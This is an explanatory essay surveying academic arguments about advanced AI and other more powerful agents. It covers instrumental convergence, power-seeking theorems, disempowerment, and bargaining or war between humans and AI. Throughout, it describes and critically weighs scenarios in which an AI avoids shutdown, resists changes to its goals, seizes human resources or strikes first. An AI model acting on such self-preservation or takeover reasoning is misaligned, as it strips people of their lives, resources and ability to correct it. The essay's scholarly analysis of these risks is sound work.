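# What happens when humans meet more powerful agents whose values differ from ours

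## What is the question, and what would count as a good or bad outcome?

Several fields study what might happen if humans met a more powerful agent with its own aims. Researchers in AI safety worry about machines that pursue goals nobody intended. Scientists who search for extraterrestrial life have debated whether it is wise to send messages into space. Philosophers ask what would happen to ordinary people if a few others greatly enhanced their own minds. All of them want to know whether the meeting would help or harm people, and they disagree partly because they have different harms in mind.

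### Three cases

Suppose a company trains an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every task, but its goals differ from the ones the company meant to give it. Or suppose a woman improves her own memory and reasoning year after year until nobody else can follow her plans, and her ambitions diverge from those of her old friends. Or suppose a civilisation fifty light years away picks up television signals leaking from Earth and decides to act on them.

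In each case, people face an agent that can do far more than they can and wants different things. The size of the gap matters because it determines whose wishes decide the outcome. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) argues that any civilisation able to reach us is probably well ahead of us. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so another civilisation has very likely had its technology for longer, and we still cannot travel between stars. If so, contact would go the way the extraterrestrials wanted. The same holds for the AI system and the enhanced woman once they are far enough ahead, which is why so much of the debate concerns what such agents would want.

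The cases differ in where the more powerful agent's wants come from. In an essay on meeting a more powerful species, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likens advanced AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but concedes that the comparison is weakened because, with AI, "we get to build the aliens". The enhanced woman starts out with human values and with a family and a reputation among people, though she may outgrow all of these. Nobody on Earth influences what an extraterrestrial civilisation wants. The cases also differ in distance, since a message and its reply across fifty light years take a century, while an AI system might already be running factories and weapons.

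In a blog post called *Robots vs. Aliens vs. …*, the economist Robin Hanson asks the same questions about robots, aliens, gods, revived Neanderthals and time-travellers. He asks whether we would expect to gain from trading with them and, as separate questions, whether we would fear that they would kill, enslave or outcompete us. One of these harms can happen without the others, as the rest of this section will show.

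An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. This definition is deliberately broad. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a similar test and counts humans as agents despite their inconsistency ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). An agent's *values* are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else, as money is for most people. *Power*, for now, is the capacity to get things done. An *upload* is a working computer emulation of a particular person's brain, and *self-modification* is an agent's deliberate change to its own abilities or motives. The enhanced woman might use either uploading or self-modification.

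### What the stronger agent wants

A hostile agent wants people to suffer or die as an end in itself. This is narrower than intending to kill, because an agent can kill deliberately without hostility, as a pest controller kills termites. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could cause the deaths of all or almost all humans by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself.

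The pest controller is closer to the *indifferent* agent, which is not hostile but gives human welfare no weight. Carlsmith illustrates indifference with a bear. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among the grizzlies of an Alaskan park, filming them and professing his love for them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary from the footage, saw in the bears' faces only "a half-bored interest in food". Carlsmith thinks the bears' blank stare is a poor guide to AI in one respect, since an advanced system would understand people extremely well. But an agent can understand people and still harm them, as a con artist does.

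An agent with *slight concern* gives human survival or human wishes a very small but nonzero weight. Even that weight may matter a good deal, because an agent with a galaxy at its disposal could look after humanity with a tiny fraction of its resources.

Lastly, the agent's values might largely overlap with ours. AI Impacts gives this as one objection to its own pessimistic argument, since people already differ in their goals and an imperfectly trained AI might still fall well inside the range of human variation. But overlap is easy to overestimate. Baum and colleagues, for example, describe a "universalist" civilisation that values life equally wherever it occurs, and so would try to maximise the total amount of life regardless of whose life it was. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also raises the concern that people who agree about what is good in the present world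 might, with much more power, choose futures that horrify one another. The enhanced woman could share nearly all our values at her present scale of action but few of those that matter at a larger one.

These four relations concern values, and an agent's behaviour may not match its values. An indifferent agent may treat people well while they are useful, and a friendly one may harm them by mistake.

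### Two kinds of power

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that much of the literature on AI risk tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, but far less of it shows that humans would lose power. Whether they would depends on the kind of power in question.

*Power-to* is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith uses "power" in this sense in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more, and the patients recover and can do more too.

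*Power-over* is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not do. When it is illegitimate, it has what Bales calls a dual nature, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's disempowerment. Bales shows that this dual nature does not support the pessimistic argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. That argument equivocates between two kinds of power, since the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, not power-over.

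Even power-over does not always disempower people. Bales borrows an example from Amy Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998), in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. It would be odd to call the players disempowered, since they consent and the coach uses the position to sharpen their skills and further their careers.

Bales then distinguishes three ways in which people can lose power.

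*Domination* means being subject to someone else's illegitimate power over you. A landlord who can evict a tenant on a whim dominates her, arguably even in a year when he leaves her alone. Bales grants that if having such power is enough, sufficiently capable AI systems would probably dominate people, so he concentrates on cases where the stronger party actually uses its power. People disagree about what makes power illegitimate. On one view, the stronger party must use its power for the weaker party's benefit, so an AI system that hired people purely for its own ends would fail that test. On another, it is enough that the weaker party does in fact benefit, so a well-paid human workforce might not count as dominated.

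Bales finds two reasons for a much stronger agent to rule people. Their labour is useful to it, and they might threaten it if left free. Neither reason applies if the agent is strong enough to do all the work itself and has nothing to fear. Domination therefore seems most likely in a middle range of power, where the agent can overpower people but still needs or fears them. Bales is unsure that such a range exists.

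*Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to build a decent life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something worthwhile. An agent can incapacitate people without giving them orders. For example, a farmer who diverts a river can ruin everyone downstream. Bales quotes an extreme version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI does not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something ...". Bales adds that this assumes an agent with goals so open-ended that it would use even those atoms.

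*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. The residents of a company town may have good houses and steady wages while a board in another country decides whether the town will exist in ten years. In Bales's large-scale version, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might flourish in that world but would have no part in most of what happened in it.

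### A scale of outcomes

Possible outcomes range from extinction, through disempowerment, to the stronger agent making people better off, for instance by curing diseases that they could not. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), a study of how humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI, covers roughly the worse half of this range. It lists four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population falls drastically over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper classifies the first three as failures to survive.

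A single scale from good to bad would combine three separate questions: whether people survive, whether they live well, and whether they keep a say in the future. The same event can turn out well on one and badly on another.

| What happens | Do people survive? | Do they live well? | Do they keep a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shares its medicine and leaves decisions to people | Yes | Better than before | Yes |
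| The agent runs everything, and runs it well | Yes | Yes | No |
| People keep Earth and the agent takes the rest of the galaxy | Yes | Yes | On Earth only |
| The agent forces people to work for it | Yes | No | No |
| The agent takes most of what people need and ignores the survivors | A few | No | Only among themselves |
| The agent kills everyone | No | No | Almost certainly not |

Opinions divide on the second row. Cappelen and colleagues would call it survival, provided that people still ran their own private lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the idea that people might lose influence to AI step by step, goes further. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to an AI that shares our values could be a very good outcome, and refusing to do so a grave mistake. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a reason to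 hesitate in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people whose every need is met but who no longer choose their goals have lost one of its two parts. The definition also allows for people to stay in control of what they care about without controlling the AI, and to lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

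Asking people whether they mind is not enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. The researchers did not count every kind of reliance. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, for example, has not lost any power that matters. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got more approval than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they allow that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. Either way, contentment is weak evidence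 that people still have a say.

The three questions are also causally linked. Bales points out that humans now make many of the important decisions and care whether humanity continues, so disenfranchising them removes a safeguard against extinction. Even if humans lived comfortably without a say, their safety would depend on the agent's continued goodwill.

A probability of "doom" means little unless the forecaster says which rows of the table it covers. The table also includes only what happens to humans, a focus that Baum and colleagues admit is in a sense selfish. Bales allows that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered us, a society in which they held most of the influence might be just, though that would not show that people ought to create it.

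### What a pessimist has to show

Any argument that the meeting will go badly has to complete a chain of four claims:

1. The agent gains far more power than people have.
2. Its values differ from theirs.
3. The difference leads it to act against them.
4. They cannot prevent it.

Writers divide the argument differently. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, holds that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed, so "capable" already means able to overcome human resistance. Cappelen and colleagues use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They find four main ways these premises could fail. The first fails if the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. The second fails if the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or if people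 reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

Since all four claims must hold, their probabilities multiply, each taken on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

P(bad outcome) = P(power) × P(values differ, given power) × P(acts against us, given both) × P(we fail to stop it, given all three)

If every term is 80%, an invented figure, the result is about 41%. If any one term is 10% instead, the result falls to about 5%. An optimist therefore needs only one reason, but it has to be very strong. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the available reasons.

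AI Impacts doubts that yes-or-no claims capture the problem, because how much more capable the agent is, how far its values differ from ours and how single-mindedly it pursues them are all matters of degree. It gives the horse as an example of a useful creature that has its own goals but is not at all zealous. A fair comparison of power would be between the agent and humans who have the best available technology, including their own AI systems. The argument for pessimism also seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and do not share all our values, so a pessimist needs to explain why they have not destroyed us. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

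People can influence more of the chain in some of the three cases than in others. By the time an extraterrestrial fleet arrives, the visitors are already more powerful than we are and we can't influence their values, so the outcome depends on what those values lead them to do. The enhanced woman begins with roughly human values and power, and people who know her may notice both changing. With AI, people still have some choice at every step, including whether to build the agent at all.

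## Why might an agent that has nothing against us still harm us?

The usual explanation for why an indifferent agent might harm people is that they live among things it could use and might get in its way. Pessimists need this explanation because they have to show that an agent whose values differ from ours would act against us. That is easy to show for a hostile agent, but an agent that gives people no weight would seem to have no reason to bother with them.

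### Different aims, same means

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can't tell whether aliens built it to make cars or computers, but she can guess that they built it for some purpose, because both jobs take energy and the cables carry a lot of it.

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources, even if nobody built these drives in. Suppose a system's only goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. If it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it, it has a reason to keep itself working and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro warned that even a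 system with a harmless goal may therefore do harm unless its designers take care.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this into a general thesis in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final aims give reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's list of such means, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow sets it out in *Instrumental Divergence*, consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The argument from there to human harm has five steps:

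1. A very intelligent agent could have almost any final aim (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).
2. Whatever its aim, it will probably achieve more if it survives, keeps that aim and has more resources.
3. So it will probably pursue these things.
4. People hold resources and are able to interfere.
5. So even an agent with no interest in people has a reason to take what they have and to stop them interfering.

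Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Since pi has no last digit, the machine can always use another computer. It could have reason to harm people because they are made of matter that could go into computers, and because they might switch it off.

An amateur playing chess against a very strong program can predict that it will win, even though she can't predict its moves. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses this example to answer critics who object that nobody can predict what a superintelligent agent would do.

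### Why not leave people alone?

In the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives two reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to humans would kill them.

One reason is that our matter and energy have other uses. Soares thinks an AI will take Earth's energy as long as it gets more than it uses to collect it. People often object that the AI could mine asteroids instead, since space holds far more energy than Earth, but Soares replies that it can take both. And if it encloses the sun to gather the light, Earth will freeze even if the AI never touches it.

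Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it contain about 100 million joules, or roughly ten days of sunlight. Over a year, the land receives more than thirty times the energy in those living things, so people may have more to fear from an agent that wants the land they live on than from one that wants their bodies.

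Soares's other reason is that humans, having made one superintelligent AI, could make another that might be a serious competitor. Soares expects that killing people would be easier than monitoring them forever. This is less convincing as a reason to kill. Bales notes that governments already keep some technologies out of private hands, and that an AI might remove the human threat similarly. A commenter under Soares's post adds that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human using very little of its resources. People would then lose much of their influence over the future, but they would survive.

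In another comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that Soares doesn't discuss quantities. He guesses that killing humans would raise an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a slight concern for them could outweigh the gain. He thinks humans are more likely to die because powerful AI systems fight each other. Industrialising a few days faster adds almost nothing to a whole civilisation's resources, but it could win one side a much larger share of them. On this view, an indifferent agent is more dangerous while it still has competitors. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

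### A region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them and chooses an action in each, and some actions yield new resources. At the end, the agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

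Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. It always follows a plan with the highest possible total score.

The model's central idea is the *cheap lunch*, a plan that returns at least the resources it uses, as a solar panel can generate the energy that went into making it. Suppose humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and a cheap lunch is available there. If carrying out that plan doesn't tie up resources the agent needs elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best plans includes it, since the agent's values give it no reason to refrain. If the agent also needs the extra resources to do better elsewhere, *every* one of its best plans extracts resources from the human region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could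 possibly lose by ruining the region.

Suppose an agent holds 99 units of resources, humans hold 1, and taking that unit uses up 0.1. The agent always prefers to have more. If it leaves humans alone, it has 99 units, and if it takes theirs, it has 99 + 1 − 0.1 = 99.9. So it takes the unit, even though it already owns nearly everything and gains less than 1%.

| Situation | Agent's units if it leaves humans alone | Agent's units if it takes | What it does |
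|---|---|---|---|
| Taking costs 0.1 | 99 | 99.9 | Takes |
| Taking costs 1.5 | 99 | 97.5 + 1 = 98.5 | Leaves them alone |
| Taking costs 0.1, with a 2% risk of ending up with 49.5 | 99 | About 98.9 on average | Leaves them alone |
| Taking costs 0.1, but the agent has no use for more than 50 | 99 | 99.9 | Has no reason to take |

The humans are completely safe if the agent expects to lose more than one unit by taking their one unit. Even a 2% chance of losing half of its 99 units is enough to deter it. Humans might also be worth more to the agent as trading partners than the one unit it could take from them.

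An agent whose wants have a limit is safer only if it already has enough. If it needed 99.5 of 100 units, it would still take the last one. Diminishing returns don't protect anyone either, because an agent that values each extra unit less than the one before still prefers 99.9 units to 99. And an agent that needs only 50 might want a reserve in case it loses some. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are unsure that this would be safe, since one good-enough plan is to build a powerful second agent that maximises.

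The theorems show only that the agent takes something, which could mean just putting a few solar panels in the Sahara. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example they call the Bit Universe to argue that it takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the human region, and enough 0s remain elsewhere to be worth changing, it destroys every bit in the human region except perhaps one.

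An agent that gives the human region some weight still doesn't leave it alone. It turns the region's bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. An agent can care a great deal about a place and still ruin it for inhabitants who liked it as it was, just as a developer who loves a village might want to turn all of it into a golf course.

The model is greatly simplified. Its agent always finds the best plan, which no real agent could do, and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits.

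### What "most goals" means

The Bit Universe starts from an agent with a particular kind of goal, but in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted a result about goals in general. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

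They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total reward available to an agent that starts in state s and acts optimally, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The agent hardly values later rewards when the discount rate γ is near 0, and values them almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1. The fraction in front converts the total into a rate per step.

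Options are valuable to an agent even before anyone knows what it wants. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down is stuck in one state, so its power, meaning the average reward it can get, is 1/2. If it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues turn this into a theorem by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. In their example, the agent can go left or right, and the states on the right offer every option that those on the left do, plus one more. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states on the two sides makes right better. So at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left. This is what they mean when they write that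 "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

Mathematical proofs show that when an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of the places where it could end up. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes that a dead one can't, so most ways of scoring those outcomes favour staying alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result. For a small example with four states where the agent could stay forever, one of which is shutdown, it proves that at least three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the rewards among those states favour avoiding shutdown.

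Turner and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, but learned behaviour is rarely optimal and real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. They also show that gaining power can be the wrong choice for an agent's goal. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. The claim most relevant here, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture.

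### From theorems to real agents

Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to acquire advanced technology first.

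To see what remains of the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single decision, it is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. But he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, keeping its current desires. He finds no general bias towards surviving or acquiring resources. A preference for future choices could even lead the agent to play Russian roulette, if surviving each round gave it another decision to make and the safe option ended the game.

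Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but the chance that someone picks exactly 500 million is still tiny.

Gallow and Turner's group disagree partly about what agents can want. In Turner's model, rewards depend only on the state of the world, while Gallow's agent can care about whole histories, including its own actions. If it loves calculating pi, it might not want to stop calculating to dismantle humanity. That is a fair point about an agent that values the activity itself, but an agent that wants as many digits as possible by the end of time will stop to do it. Most possible desires in Gallow's sense also have no pattern, whereas a real agent's aims, however strange, are likely to have some.

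In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute Omohundro's claim that agents tend to keep their goals. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, people might find it easier to correct a powerful agent than Omohundro thought.

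Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how strongly an agent would pursue power. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A pessimist who predicts catastrophe must show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a much stronger claim than saying they would find power useful, or even seek some of it.

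Thorstad doesn't think Turner's theorem supports the stronger claim. An agent acts on its own reward function, so it isn't clear why shuffled versions of that function should help us predict what it will do. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either engineers could easily make an agent harmless by adding Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case counting states is little help in predicting how it would treat shutdown either. This seems a serious problem for using the theorem to forecast behaviour, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that an agent with a definite, long-lasting aim usually can't pursue it after shutdown.

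In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a different difficulty for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The weight on the human region is an input, so designers could make it large. They could also limit how much the agent can gain from extra resources, or forbid certain acts. He finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for humans would treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans without a thought for their welfare. These remedies apply to agents that people design, however, and not to an extraterrestrial civilisation. The Bit Universe also suggests that a large weight protects the region's inhabitants only if the agent wants roughly what they want for it.

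Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap at an earlier stage of the argument. Bostrom claims that resources "promote" almost any goal, so he needs an account of what promoting a goal is. It might mean making success more probable or fitting the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The milk case shows the difficulty with the probability account, since an agent already certain to deliver the milk can't make success more probable by acquiring a dairy.

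### From the agent's gain to our loss

Even an agent that seeks power need not take it from anyone. As Bales pointed out, the argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it confuses power-to (the ability to achieve things) with power-over (control over others). Turner's formula concerns only power-to, since it measures what one agent can achieve and doesn't refer to anyone else.

Bales then repairs the argument. An agent can gain power-to in ways that deprive people, by stealing resources or using up a limited supply. A new mining technique might leave everyone with more metal, but if the agent takes the last easily reached ore, there is none left for others. The agent can also use its power in ways that make the world less habitable.

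How much people would lose depends largely on what Bales calls the scope of the agent's goals. A *narrowly scoped* goal might be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular stock. An agent with this goal needs only a little data and computing power, and it has nothing left to do once it has given the advice. A *broadly scoped* goal might be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. An agent with that goal could always use more of what people have, and even minor human interference would reduce how much money it could make.

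Agents with narrow goals could still harm people. Many agents with modest needs could together take what people need to live. If seizing control of civilisation were easy enough, a coalition of such agents might agree to do it and share the benefits. Bales thinks this second scenario relies on strong assumptions. He also thinks that whether AI systems will have broad goals is an open empirical question, and he finds the existing arguments for the most extreme scenarios speculative.

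### What the argument depends on

The case for expecting severe harm from an indifferent agent rests mainly on four assumptions: that the agent gives humans no weight, that it never has enough, that it plans far ahead, and that it can take from people with little effort or risk.

Without the first, the agent takes from people only if it gains more elsewhere than it thinks it would lose by harming them. The enhanced woman from the earlier example would probably count her family's deaths as a large loss, at least initially, but a machine or an extraterrestrial might not.

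Without the second assumption, an agent loses most of its reason to want our resources, but Soares's point about rivals still applies. An agent that needs only 50 units, but needs them for a thousand years, still has a reason to make sure nobody can take them away.

An agent with a longer planning horizon has more reason to seize what humans have, because seizure usually uses resources now and brings gains later. Suppose that taking the humans' land uses 10 units of resources and then yields 1 unit a year. An agent that must finish its work within five years leaves the land alone, while one that plans for a century takes it. Turner and colleagues limit their conjecture about accumulating resources to agents with a discount factor γ close to 1, which care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

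Whether harming us is worth the effort and resources therefore depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. Over a long enough period, an agent that always wants more will find almost any one-time use of resources worthwhile if it brings further gains. The risk of losing what it already has could still deter it, as could the loss of something that only living people can provide.

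## When would a stronger agent trade with us instead of taking what we have?

An agent that wants what people have can take it or bargain for it, and taking it by force usually destroys some of it. Political scientists have long studied how states make the same choice. They find it puzzling that wars happen, since the two sides could have agreed beforehand to the same settlement without losing lives and money.

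### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a gamble in which both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger side would win a war 90% of the time, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. On average, the stronger side would get 90 − 5 = 85 from a war, and the weaker side 10 − 5 = 5. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 85 and 95 to war.

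In general, if p is the stronger side's average winnings and the war costs the stronger side a and the weaker side b, both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between

p − a and p + b

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined losses the two sides avoid by not fighting.

If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99%, it can expect 94 from a war, while the weaker side can expect 1 − 5 = −4. The stronger side might still let the weaker side keep up to 6 to avoid the cost of a war, but it doesn't have to, because the weaker side would rather hand over the whole prize than fight.

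| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | War is worth, to the stronger side | War is worth, to the weaker side | Stronger side's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 85 | 5 | 85 to 95 |
| 99% | 5 | 94 | −4 | 94 to 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 0 | 98 to 100 |

Who makes the offers partly determines where in the range they settle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a simple case in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A much stronger agent could probably insist on being the one to make that offer.

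People might fight anyway if being left with nothing meant starvation, since a war could hardly leave them worse off. With nothing to lose, they would value their 1% chance of winning at 1% of the total, and the stronger side would have to leave them at least that much, which is still a very small share.

So Fearon's result gives us a reason to expect a deal, but not to expect a good one. Both sides would prefer the deal to war, but it could still leave us worse off than we were before the stronger agent arrived. When someone hands a mugger her wallet, for example, both of them prefer that to a fight, but she is worse off than if they had never met.

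The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks the sides can divide most prizes, if only by paying compensation or by drawing lots, which is apparently how Mafia families shared out construction contracts. Powell adds that even when only one side can have the prize, both would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war than to fight. But whoever loses the draw may refuse to accept the outcome.

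### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Overconfidence can rule out any deal that both sides would accept. Suppose the weaker side in the first example thinks it has a 25% chance of winning, when its real chance is 10%. It won't accept less than 20, and the stronger side won't accept less than 85. Together they need 105, but there is only 100 to share.

Two sides that disagree about who would win a war could talk it over, but Fearon points out that each has reasons to mislead the other. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that wanted to prove it could defeat us would have a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration would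 show us what we needed to defend.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning more than human enemies usually do. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of military victory from an AI's score on a multiple-choice test. There are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and biological weapons might not work against a machine. Humans and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who think of AI as a docile servant may not see it as a party they could bargain with.

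Even two sides that knew everything about each other could fail to reach a deal because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. This is called a *commitment problem*, and Powell shows how it happens when power is shifting. For example, humans and AI systems might share 100 units of resources every year. A war would give the winner everything from then on but permanently reduce the yearly total to 90.

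- Humans have a 60% chance of winning today, so a war now would bring them 54 a year on average.
- By next year the AI systems' chance will have risen from 40% to 60%. They will then be able to insist on 54 a year, leaving humans at most 46.
- The AI systems could offer humans all 100 units this year, but that wouldn't make up for losing 8 units in every later year, if humans care enough about the future.

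So humans attack now, even though a permanent agreement giving them 57 units a year would have suited both sides. The AI systems might sincerely offer that agreement today, but next year they would gain by breaking it.

When both sides care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war in this kind of case is

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys 10%, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. A shift of only 5 points would leave humans with as much as 59.5 units a year, and they would have no reason to attack.

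Sudden jumps in power are therefore more dangerous than slow growth. Goldstein gives reasons to expect jumps from AI, since new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger systems, and AI systems may help improve their successors. AI systems might also foresee a human attack and strike first. The enhanced woman's neighbours could also face the choice of whether to strike first if they expected her to be far too powerful for them to stop in a year's time.

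Some deals change how much power each side has in later negotiations. For example, an AI would become weaker by letting people install an off-switch, and people would become weaker by letting the AI improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually hard.

An advantage in striking first makes peace harder to keep. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In the earlier example, suppose the stronger side wins 95% of the time if it attacks first but only 80% if the other side does. The stronger side now needs 90 to keep the peace and the weaker side needs 15, so together they again need 105.

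Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities.

His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect. These seem most useful early on. People can't limit the growth of an agent they no longer control, and giving it a territory would also give it more power.

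### Could law and trade keep the peace?

Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire to, he observed, would look for low prices and neighbours unlikely to rob her rather than study surveys of its people's values. If robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, he thought, we could live comfortably on what we owned, even if we had no useful skills left to sell.

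Whether property law would protect us depends on the robots continuing to include us in it. Robots that needed property law among themselves might hesitate to rob humans, in case the robbery made everyone's property less secure. But humans would be easy to tell apart from robots, so a rule that protected only robots might be just as stable. Human law also works partly because most people, including most police officers and judges, want to be seen to behave well. A population without that motive would need much stricter enforcement, and someone would have to watch the enforcers too.

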